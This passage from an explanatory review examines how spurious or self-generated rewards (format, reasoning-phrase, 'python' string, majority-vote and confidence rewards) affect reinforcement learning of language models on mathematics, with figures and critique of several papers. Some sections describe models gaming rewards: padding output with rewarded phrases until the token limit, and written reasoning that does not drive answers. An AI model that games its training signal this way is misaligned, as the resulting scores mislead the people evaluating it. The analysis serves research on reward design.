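Some experiments outside mathematics remove the format reward and keep the task reward. In *TPRU* (2026), which trains a vision-language model to understand sequences and procedures, this lowered the test score only from 75.7% to 74.4%. The paper concludes that format is not the main driver of the model's reasoning ability. The experiment can't quite establish that, because a task reward that depends on extracting the answer from the output will teach the format anyway.

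Agents that use tools may learn the required format too slowly from the task reward alone. The agents in *Agent World Model* (2026) must call software tools in an exact format at every step. Without a separate format reward, more than 20% of their output still had format errors after 50 training steps, and task completion levelled off below 40%. With the format reward, errors soon fell to a low level. Correct formatting is part of the skill of using these tools, so it would be odd to subtract its contribution from the measured gain.

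### The baseline to beat

When a claim is about mathematical reasoning, it is reasonable to subtract the gain from a format reward. If a method does no better than a format-reward run, its benchmark gain is no evidence that it improved the model's mathematical reasoning. If it does better, boxing answers and finishing responses can't explain the difference, but a change in style, such as more frequent use of code, still might.

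## What does a reward for reasoning phrases or for code teach?

Researchers can also reward a style of reasoning without checking the answer or whether it is boxed. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for stock phrases such as "first, I need to" and called this the *reasoning-pattern reward*. Shao and colleagues rewarded use of the word "python". Both rewards produced large gains on some Qwen models.

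### Forty phrases

Lv and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B with an ordinary correctness reward and picked out 40 phrases that appeared often in its output. Some announce a step ("we know that", "first,", "therefore"), and others a second look ("wait", "let me check", "alternatively"). They then started again from the untrained model and replaced the correctness reward with

$$R = \max\left(0,\ \frac{m}{40} - \rho\right)$$

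Here $m$ is the number of listed phrases that appear in the response. The repetition penalty $\rho$ is the number of different 20-word sequences that occur more than once, divided by the total number of 20-word sequences. A response with 12 of the phrases and no repetition gets 0.30, whether its answer is right or wrong. The paper describes a reward for every occurrence, but its sample code counts each phrase only once, so using "wait" ten times earns no more than using it once. The code also misspells "makes sense", so a perfect score was probably impossible.

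The training used PPO, 57,000 mathematics problems and 4 rollouts per problem. The model started at 5% on MATH-500 and peaked at 70.21% with the phrase reward and 75.85% with the correctness reward. The peak gain from the phrase reward was therefore 92% of the peak gain from the correctness reward.

That share depends heavily on the 5% starting score. Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same untrained model with a different prompt, so more than half of the 65-point gain may only have brought the model to a level it could already reach. With 41.6% as the starting score, the recovered share would be 84%. The sample code has no term for a box or an answer tag, so if unreadable answers kept the first score down, the phrase reward must have fixed them indirectly, perhaps because a response with "first," "next," and "finally," is usually a worked solution that ends in an answer. Lv and colleagues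 didn't test a format reward in the same set-up, so it's unclear whether rewarding phrases worked any better than rewarding boxes would have.

The phrase reward also depended indirectly on the answer key, because its 40 phrases came from a model already trained on correctness. The reward therefore passed on some of that model's style. This is less of a concern because, as Lv and colleagues note, the same phrases were common in models trained on noisier rewards. A cleaner control would have used phrases from the untrained model, or equally common phrases unrelated to reasoning.

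### Why reward phrases at all?

The idea came from an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the correctness reward for a random 40% of problems, so that wrong answers got 1 and right answers got 0. The model still peaked at 72.02%. They inferred that the wrong answers must contain valuable reasoning, since rewarding them did so little harm.

A simpler explanation is that training still favors right answers, only more weakly. If a fraction $p$ of problems have reversed rewards, a right answer receives $1-p$ on average and a wrong one receives $p$, a difference of $1-2p$. At 40% the difference is still +0.2. At 50% it is zero, and training collapsed at exactly that level. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether wrong answers contain good reasoning. The phrase reward is better evidence because it doesn't involve comparing the answer with anything.

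### After the peak

The phrase-trained model later fell below 70%. As training went on, it would reason for a few steps, go back over them, and repeat this until it hit the 4,096-token limit without giving a final answer. In one example, it had already found the right answer but kept going. The repetition penalty didn't catch this because the model tried a different approach each time.

The phrase list probably encouraged this behavior. About twelve of the 40 phrases, such as "try again", "not working" and "doesn't work", are used to introduce another attempt or describe a failed one. A short solution that is right the first time doesn't need them, so it earns less than a long one with several false starts. Since each phrase counts only once, the model earns more by using more of the phrases on the list, which takes more text.

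As with the format reward, stopping at the peak requires an answer key. The 92% is the share at that peak, and the share at the end of the run would be lower.

Qwen2.5-3B gave similar results. Its peak score with the phrase reward was comparable to its peak with the correctness reward, and on AIME 2024 the phrase reward gave the highest peak of all the set-ups. Llama-3.1-8B was much weaker even with a clean correctness reward, and its MATH-500 score fell to 0 when 30% of the rewards were reversed. Lv and colleagues also tried the phrase reward on Llama, but they don't discuss the result.

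The decline did not appear when the phrase reward only supplemented another reward. On open-ended requests for help, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a learned reward model that was 65% accurate, and added a small phrase bonus whenever the reward model's score was low. GPT-4o compared the answers with those from training on an 85%-accurate reward model. The bonus cut the margin by which losses exceeded wins from 25% to 8%.

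### Python that never runs

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). It wrote a short Python program, then the output 10.816653826391969, then the answer $3\sqrt{13}$. The model could not run the program and generated the output as ordinary text, yet the number is correct. Shao and colleagues call this behavior *code reasoning* and detect it by looking for the string "python" in the response.

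Before any reinforcement learning, four of their models wrote code on MATH-500, with very different success.

| Model | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

The first version of the paper reports Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without code as 28.0% in the introduction and 35.0% in a table. Only 28.0% fits the overall score, since 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4, while 35.0% would give 51.8.

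The model may choose code for problems it would have solved anyway, so the 33-point gap does not show that code makes the answers right. Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in a benchmark problem, but stopped writing code when they retold the problem as a different story. They suspect that it saw many solutions with code during pretraining. If so, code may partly be a sign that a problem looks familiar to the model.

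Every reward except the random one raised code use to about 90% within 15 training steps, and accuracy rose too. The random reward worked more slowly but eventually raised code use to 95.6%. Shao and colleagues attribute its effect to the 20% clipping limit. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't reach the upper limit, which would be 1.02, but a token at 0.02 reaches it at 0.024. Clipping therefore restrains rare choices more than common ones, and code was already common. Without clipping, code use did not rise in the same way and accuracy did not improve reliably, though a few runs reached high scores by chance.

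### Which problems produced the gain

Shao and colleagues' Partial Contribution Score divides the gain among four groups of the 500 test problems, according to whether the model used code or prose before and after training. For a group $d$ it is

$$C_d = \frac{\text{right after in } d - \text{right before in } d}{\text{right after in all} - \text{right before in all}}$$

In the format run, the model switched from prose to code on 152 problems. It solved 36 of them before training and 119 afterwards, an increase of 83. The number solved across the whole test rose by 110, so this group contributed 75% of the gain. Averaged over the five rewards at step 150, the switch from prose to code contributed 58.3% of the gain.

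That average covers very different runs, as the published group sizes and accuracies show.

| Reward | Responses with code at step 150 | Gain from prose to code | Gain from staying in prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 47% | 25% | 43% |
| Majority vote | 72% | 50% | 21% |
| Wrong labels | 86% | 59% | 15% |
| Format | 93% | 75% | 7% |
| Random | 82% | 82% | 21% |

Under the correctness reward, code use fell below its starting level of 65% by step 150. About two thirds of that run's gain came from problems the model ended up solving in prose, including some it had first tried with code. By this measure, the model learned something from the correctness reward that it mostly did not learn from the format and random rewards, even though the runs' MATH-500 scores were fairly close.

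Accuracy rose at least as much on problems that stayed in prose as on those that switched to code, so the switch may not have caused most of the gain from the control rewards. In the correctness run, accuracy rose from 28% to 88% on the 103 problems that stayed in prose and from 28% to 78% on the 72 that switched. In the random run, it rose 48 points on the 33 problems that stayed in prose and 45 points on the 142 that switched. The prose-to-code group contributes so much to the random run's total gain largely because it is big and started with low accuracy. The model may have kept prose for the easier problems, so this comparison doesn't prove that code was useless.

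Accuracy also rose on the problems that the model kept solving in prose, so something other than code must have helped. Learning to finish its answers is a good candidate. With its default prompt, untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave a readable answer 78.9% of the time. If its unreadable responses would have been right as often as its readable ones, making them all readable would raise the score from 49.4% to 62.6%. That increase is 13 of the 22 points that the format reward had gained by step 150. Switching to code could be one of the ways the model learned to finish.

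The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B did the opposite, writing less code under the correctness, majority-vote and wrong-label rewards. Problems where it switched from code to prose contributed 93.9% of its gain. This fits its higher accuracy in prose, but it initially used code on 92.2% of problems, so nearly all of the gain had to come from those problems.

### Forcing the model to use code

Shao and colleagues also changed code use deliberately, which is a better test of cause. Their simplest method was to start every response with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's from 36.2% to 60.4%. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 41.6% to 22.2% and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. The two models that already calculated well in code gained the most. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which never wrote code on its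 own, also rose from 3.0% to 13.0%, but because it started so low, some of this gain may come from more readable answers.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though, a meaningless prompt worked even better. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same team, reports that a paragraph of "lorem ipsum" placeholder text raised the score by 19.4 points, to 68.8%. Two ordinary mathematics prompts from other projects reached 61.6% and 63.2%. So part of the 15-point gain from forced Python may come from replacing the default prompt, which suits this model badly. The large difference between models is harder to explain this way, but we can't use it to work out how many of the 15 points come from code.

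The next test used a phrase reward with a single phrase, rewarding any response that contained the string "python". Within 20 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers. Both Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the forced opening, and the other models gained little.

The reward for "python" mostly stops training the model once nearly every response contains the word. At 99% code use, all 16 rollouts contain it in about 85% of groups, and the reward gives no training signal in those groups. The 40-phrase reward, like the length reward, still gives different scores to responses in the same group, so it can keep changing the model long after the useful changes have happened.

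### Forbidding code

For the opposite test, Shao and colleagues turned three of their rewards into compound rewards, which gave a response 1 only if it met the original condition and did not contain "python". They ran each for 60 steps.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format reward stopped helping once code was forbidden. The wrong-label reward still raised scores as much as before on MATH-500, but less on AMC and AIME. The correctness reward still produced gains.

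The format result supports the importance of code, but it doesn't show that all of the format gain came from code. The ban pushes the model from a method that was right 61% of the time towards one that was right 28% of the time, so a model that switched completely and learned nothing else would drop to about 28%. A format reward could still improve boxing and finishing under the ban, but those gains might only offset this loss. The wrong-label result is harder to explain by code, because that run lost its preferred method and did just as well on MATH-500.

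The ban on code often helped models that are bad at code. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse under the plain format and wrong-label rewards, but it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively, when the ban was added. Neither reward checks for right answers, yet both improved the model when combined with a ban based on knowledge of its bad habit. A control reward that fails on a model may therefore simply encourage the wrong habit for that model.

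### Repetition as a rival explanation

Shao and colleagues noticed that answers with code often avoid the loops that Qwen2.5-Math models tend to get stuck in. So they tried a reward that gives 0 if any string is repeated more than 10 times and 1 otherwise. It improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC, but had little effect on the other models or made them worse.

The pattern across models is much the same as for the Python reward, so it is difficult to tell whether rewarding Python helps because code is a good way to calculate or because responses with code are more likely to finish. Comparing code and prose only among finished responses could separate the two explanations. If the 33-point gap shrank to almost nothing, most of the benefit of code would come from finishing.

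In the 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues present code as a case study of a habit that clipping can amplify. They never claimed it was the whole explanation. Gupta and Joshi list code alongside two competing explanations, memorized test problems and the model's general strength, and consider the question open.

### Do the words do any work?

Even if a style of reasoning goes with right answers, the model may not need the text to reach them. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting the reasoning short. They kept only the first $k$ tokens, forced the model to answer, and compared the probability $p_k$ of its original answer with the probability $p_T$ after all $T$ tokens. Their score, the *causal importance of reasoning*, is the average difference:

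$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is zero when two distributions are the same. A score near zero means the model would have given almost the same answer without the reasoning.

They trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B with correctness rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem. The score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. A second measure tested whether another model, GPT-4o-mini, would give the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together. This measure fell on 17 tasks. On the tasks where both measures ended very low, a model trained to answer directly, without reasoning, did about as well or better.

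The reasoning became more important mainly on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. In geometry, for example, the trained model wrote out slopes and line equations and used them to find the answer. On a matrix task, its accuracy improved even though its reasoning shrank to vague plans.

So a correctness reward can raise accuracy without making the model depend on what it writes, and there is even less reason to expect a phrase reward to create that dependence. The evidence is indirect, because Yu and colleagues did not test models trained on phrases or code, and their main tasks are not competition mathematics. The score also falls when a model keeps writing after its answer is certain. If the answer becomes certain a tenth of the way through, the score is about a tenth of what it would be if that happened at the end, even if the first tenth was essential.

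The late-stage responses in Lv and colleagues' experiment would probably score low for this reason. In their example, everything the model wrote after finding the right answer earned phrase reward at best, and it prevented the model from submitting that answer.

Neither Lv and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues cut their models' reasoning short in this way. The test would be fairly easy for unexecuted Python, because one could stop the response just before the program, or just before its invented output, and ask for the answer. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gave $3\sqrt{13}$, it would not have needed the program to reach that answer.

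## Why can agreement among a model's own answers stand in for the right answer?

A model that solves a problem only 20% of the time can still find the right answer by voting, provided its wrong answers are scattered. If no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, the right one will usually be the most common among 64 samples. The majority-vote reward relies on this. Voting can be much less reliable than a single attempt when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. If it gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer the other 40%, the wrong answer wins a 64-sample vote about 93% of the time.

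### Turning a vote into a reward

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed test-time reinforcement learning, the majority-vote method that Shao and colleagues later reran on ten models. For each problem, the model writes 64 solutions. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label. Solutions that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the 64 solutions, as it would with a correctness reward. The next time the problem comes up, the program takes a new majority vote over the updated model's solutions.

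In Shao and colleagues' majority-vote run, which gained 27.1 points on MATH-500, the labels were fixed, so they couldn't improve along with the model. In TTRL, the labels change with the model, getting better as it improves and worse if it drifts towards a mistake.

Unlike that run, TTRL trains on the benchmark's own questions, though without their answers. Comparing it with a correctness run on separate problems would be unfair, because only the TTRL model would have practised on the test questions. Zuo and colleagues therefore also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 questions with the true answers. TTRL's accuracy curve stayed close to that of the run with true answers, so the recovered share in this set-up is close to 100%.

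Recomputed labels can also work for a while on problems outside the training set. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems. Early in training, the majority-vote reward matched or beat the correctness reward on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, though accuracy later collapsed.

### What TTRL gained

The table shows some of Zuo and colleagues' pass@1 scores before and after TTRL, with separate training for each benchmark. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

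| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

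The largest AIME gain, 27.3 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, equals about eight of the 30 problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained this model on one benchmark, its scores on the others rose too, so it wasn't just settling on answers to the questions it was trained on.

Zuo and colleagues also tried seven models outside the Qwen family. Six of them gained between 5.4 and 17.7 points on MATH-500, and the seventh had little room to improve because it started at 89.6%. These results are hard to reconcile with Shao and colleagues' rerun, in which TTRL usually did nothing for Llama and OLMo. Earlier training may explain part of the difference, since all seven of Zuo and colleagues' models had already been through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, while Shao and colleagues also tested base versions. It can't explain all of it, because some of Shao and colleagues' models were instruction-tuned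 too.

Part of the gain probably comes from the model finishing its answers within the token limit. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each separately. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 22.3% of the hardest, a surprisingly small difference if its failures were due to weak mathematical ability. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy rose to 71.2%. Accuracy on the hardest problems rose only to 39.2%.

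Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on hard problems to the model lacking the necessary knowledge. That may be right, but the long responses to easy problems look like the repetition that Wang and colleagues found in the same model. A response that never reaches an answer can't match the majority answer, so the majority-vote reward also trains the model to finish its responses, much as a format reward does.

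### When the winning answer is wrong

If 3 of 8 rollouts share a wrong answer, 2 are right, and 3 are wrong in other ways, the shared wrong answer wins the vote.

| Rollouts | Majority-vote reward | Correctness reward | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 with the popular wrong answer | 1 | 0 | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| 2 right | 0 | 1 | −0.77 | +1.73 |
| 3 wrong in other ways | 0 | 0 | −0.77 | −0.58 |

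Only the last 3 of the 8 rewards match those a true check would give. Zuo and colleagues call such a reward a "lucky hit", because the program correctly gives a wrong answer 0 even though it compared the answer with a wrong label.

Lucky hits become more common as the model's wrong answers become more varied. On AIME 2024, the initial votes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the right label for only 37% of problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's most frequent answer made up 16.6% of its responses on average, so even a wrong label led to few wrong rewards. Zuo and colleagues argue that this is why TTRL works even when most of the voted labels are wrong.

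The 92% should be compared with the accuracy of giving every response a reward of 0. The model solved 12.9% of AIME attempts before training, so that constant reward would have been correct about 87% of the time while teaching the model nothing. In the group of 8, it would agree with the true check 6 times, twice as often as the vote did. Zuo and colleagues note that weaker models get more accurate rewards, but much of this is because they give more wrong answers.

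Lucky hits also don't help the model find the right answer. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so when the label is wrong, only responses that give that wrong answer get positive advantages, however many lucky hits there are. Correct responses get negative advantages, as do the other wrong ones. The useful signal must come from problems where the vote is right.

The share of rewarded responses that were right is more informative, and the AIME numbers allow a rough estimate of it. If 16.6% of responses were rewarded, 12.9% were right, and 8% were given the wrong reward, counting both wrongly rewarded and wrongly unrewarded responses, then about 10.7% were both right and rewarded. That is 65% of the rewarded responses and 83% of the right ones. Zuo and colleagues measured the 12.9% with less random sampling than they used in training, so the success rate in training may have been lower,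 which would bring the 65% down towards a half. Even a half would be about four times the 12.9% expected if rewards were assigned at random. The vote therefore carried information about correctness, even though most of its labels on this benchmark were wrong.

A multiple-choice question with four options has only three possible wrong answers, so a wrong label will often match a large share of the responses. This may be one reason GPQA scores changed so little, between −1.4 and +4.9 points across six models, although models specialized in mathematics may also lack the scientific knowledge the questions require.

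### Which votes to trust

Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, sampled 64 responses to each problem and compared how often an answer appeared with whether it was right. Frequent answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong. On 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, this pattern was fairly reliable for answers that appeared at least 45 times or at most 5 times, but frequency predicted correctness poorly for answers in between.

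They explain this with Bayes' rule. If $x$ is an answer's frequency, then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right}\mid x)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} + \log\frac{p(x\mid\text{right})}{p(x\mid\text{wrong})}$$

In the middle range, right and wrong answers reach a given frequency about equally often, so the last term is close to zero and the vote adds little information. The first term depends on the difficulty of the test. Suppose a certain frequency is three times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. If a quarter of all answers are right, an answer with that frequency has a 50% chance of being right. If only a tenth are right, the chance is 25%. A level of agreement that is good enough on MATH-500 can therefore be misleading on AIME, where fewer answers are right.

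GRPO gives each response with the winning answer a larger advantage when that answer has fewer votes. If the winning answer has a share $m$ of the group's votes, the advantage is $\sqrt{(1-m)/m}$. This is +3.11 per response for a winner with 6 votes out of 64, but only +0.65 for a winner with 45. Yu and colleagues object that this gives the largest advantages to the least reliable labels. Learning more from a rare success makes sense when a true answer key confirms it, but without one, a winning answer with few votes is a poorly supported guess.

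However, GRPO's total upward push on the winning answer is largest when agreement is in the middle range. It is 18.7 for 6 responses at +3.11 each, 32 when exactly half the group agrees, and 29.2 for 45 responses at +0.65 each.

Removing the normalization raised TTRL's AIME 2024 score on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.8% to 20.6% and its MATH-500 score from 73.0% to 75.0%. The AIME gain is only about one and a half problems. Yu and colleagues also tried training on responses selected to avoid answers of middling frequency. On its own, this selection raised the average over three benchmarks by 3.4 points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but changed it by only +0.2 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and −0.3 on Qwen2.5-3B. If ambiguous answers are the main source of noise, as Yu and colleagues argue, that noise seems to do little harm to the two Qwen models.

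The stricter method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. But filtering by frequency can't recover a right answer that the model seldom gives. Wu, Tan and colleagues report in *Beyond Majority Voting* that right answers are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks.

### Where repeated voting leads

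He and colleagues worked out what happens when a model keeps rewarding its own majority answer. They start from an objective that maximizes the reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model. At the optimum, the probability of every solution that reaches the majority answer is multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, and then all probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If the majority answer had probability $p$, its new probability is

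$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $p = 0.4$ and $\beta = 1$, the numerator is $0.4 \times 2.718 = 1.087$ and the denominator is $1.087 + 0.6 = 1.687$, so $p'$ is about 0.64. It rises to 0.83 after a second round and 0.93 after a third. In real training, a single update moves the model only part of the way to each optimum.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is right. If a wrong answer starts at 0.4 and the right one at 0.3, the first full round cuts the right answer to 0.18. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the same failure, in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and its share of the vote grows each round.

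He and colleagues prove that $p$ converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same throughout training and every update makes real progress towards its optimum. The model ends up giving only the answer that won the first vote. The solutions that reach this answer keep their original proportions relative to each other, and all the others disappear. If every update reached its optimum, each round would eventually multiply the remaining probability $1-p$ by $e^{-1/\beta}$, or about 0.37 when $\beta = 1$.

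The derivation also resets the reference model to the current one after each round. With a fixed reference, the optimum in the example would stay at 0.64 however long training lasted. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model can therefore prevent complete convergence, though many recipes omit the penalty.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer to each problem never changed, and its share of the responses rose from between 6.6% and 15.1% to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. This is good evidence for the theorem on isolated problems, but the vote is far more stable with 1,024 rollouts than with the 8 they normally used.

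If the increases in $p$ become too small, $p$ can keep rising but level off below 1. Something similar happens in GRPO when agreement is high, because in most groups every answer then gets the same reward, and those groups contribute nothing to the policy gradient.

If the majority changes, the model can end up with a different answer, for better or worse. This must have happened often in TTRL, because trained models beat the untrained model's vote, which the theorem sets as the upper limit on their accuracy. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, its average single-sample accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of the untrained model's 16-sample vote. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single samples after training also beat the original 64-sample vote on every benchmark they compared.

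The likely reason is that TTRL trains on a whole benchmark at once. What the model learns on one problem, including how to finish a response, can change which answer is most common on another. Such changes are rare when the model trains on one problem alone. He and colleagues trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, using a confidence reward, which similarly reinforces existing preferences. The model's most likely answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

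The theorem describes what voting leads to, but it doesn't help judge in advance whether the first vote is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the field as lacking a formal account of when such labels are reliable.

### How much correctness is in the vote?

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theorem that the majority-vote reward can't contain more information about the true reward than the answers themselves do. We learn little about voting from it, because the answer fully determines the true reward, so the same inequality would also hold for a coin toss. How much information the vote retains varies with the problem and has to be measured.

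A model can also improve without using this information. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, none of the pseudo-labels was right, but the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. Those gains can't have come from learning the right answers to the 32 problems.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Shao and colleagues' wrong-label run came within about 3 points of their majority-vote run. This also suggests that most of the gain from voting on that model may have had little to do with the labels being correct. Correct labels probably mattered more on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, where the wrong-label reward did not help.

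The majority-vote reward is therefore best treated as a weak correctness reward. If another method beats it, the additional gain comes from something other than agreement among the model's own answers.

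## Why can a model's own confidence serve as a reward?

A majority vote needs final answers that a program can extract and compare, but two good essays or computer programs may not match. A confidence reward can score any text because it uses only the probabilities that the model gave to possible tokens while writing.

The case for using a model's confidence as a reward rests on two claims, that confident answers are more often right and that training on this reward makes the model more confident. Experiments support both claims fairly well, but the conclusion that the training will make the model more accurate doesn't follow from them.

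### Three measures of confidence

At each position, the model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary $V$ a probability $p(v)$. The *entropy* of this distribution is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v)\log p(v)$$

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability, and largest when all tokens are equally likely. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes RENT, a method that rewards a response with the negative of its average entropy per token. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum over tokens instead.

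Intuitor, from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses *self-certainty*. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between a uniform distribution $U$ and the model's own, averaged over all positions. At one position it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p) = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\log\big(|V|\,p(v)\big)$$

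Swapping the two distributions gives $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U) = \log|V| - H(p)$, so minimizing entropy also moves the model away from uniform, but under a different measure of distance.

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Self-certainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.5, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 2.42 |

In the first row, the entropy is $0.7 \times 0.357 + 0.3 \times 2.303 = 0.94$, and the self-certainty is $-\frac{1}{4}(\log 2.8 + 3\log 0.4) = 0.43$. By both measures, a model that gives one token 97% probability is more confident than one that gives it 70%.

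In the last row, the model splits almost all the probability about evenly between two tokens. Its entropy is four times as high as in the 97% case, which indicates less confidence, but its self-certainty is also higher, which indicates more. They disagree because entropy weights each token by its probability, so very unlikely tokens barely count, while self-certainty weights all tokens equally. Since Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, self-certainty largely measures how little probability the model gives to tokens it would almost never write.

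The *sequence log-probability* uses only the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ that the model actually wrote in response to a prompt $x$:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t)$$

With the probabilities in the first row, the most likely token adds −0.36 to the response's log-probability, and any other token adds −2.30. Over many samples, these values average −0.94, which is the negative entropy. Log-probability and negative entropy, each summed over a whole response, therefore have the same expected value, but they can rank individual responses differently.

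Both sums favor short responses, because an extra token can only lower them. At a probability of 0.9 per token, 100 tokens have a log-probability of −10.5 and 200 tokens have −21.1. Averaging removes this bias, but then adding predictable text can raise the score. Zhao and colleagues tested the sum and the average of log-probability as separate rewards. Responses quickly shrank under the sum and grew too long under the average, and accuracy suffered in both cases. Agarwal and colleagues got good results from the sum on a different model, though they used a validation set to stop their runs early.

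### Loss, reward or decoding step

The simplest form of *entropy minimization* uses entropy directly as a loss. The model writes a response, and gradient descent then lowers the entropy at each position in it. If $z_v$ is the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, then

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v} = -p(v)\,\big(\log p(v) + H(p)\big)$$

A descent step therefore raises the logits of tokens with a probability above $e^{-H}$ and lowers the rest, without comparing one response with another. For the distribution (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), this threshold is about 0.39, so the step raises the first token's logit and lowers the other three.

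When negative entropy is the reward, each response gets a single score. GRPO compares these scores across responses to the same problem and makes the more confident responses more likely. This can favor one solution method over another, rather than only making the model more confident in each token it wrote.

Agarwal and colleagues also minimize entropy at inference, without changing any weights. Before choosing each token, they take 5 to 15 gradient steps on the logits, and they set a minimum entropy to keep the distribution from becoming too concentrated. The most likely token stays the same, so the method has no effect when the model always picks that token. It is similar to sampling at a lower temperature, which makes the output less random.

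On five mathematics benchmarks, the inference method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 40.5% to 42.0% and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 19.6% to 21.7%. Simply lowering the temperature at uncertain positions did better, reaching 43.3% and 23.1%. These gains are small, but the baseline runs already used a temperature of 0.1, which left little randomness to remove.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that the method raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on the main problems of SciCode, a test of scientific programming, from 4.6% to 10.7%, above GPT-4o's 9.2%. These scores fit a set of 65 problems, so the model went from solving three to solving seven, and GPT-4o solved six.

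### What confidence training gained

Zhao and colleagues ran GRPO on 7,500 problems from the MATH collection, with self-certainty in place of the correctness reward. Agarwal and colleagues used 35,000 mathematics prompts and 4 rollouts per prompt. The table compares their results on MATH-500. The results from Agarwal and colleagues are for the negative-entropy reward and a correctness run with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout with the average of the others.

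| Confidence reward | Model | Start | Correctness | Confidence | Recovered share |
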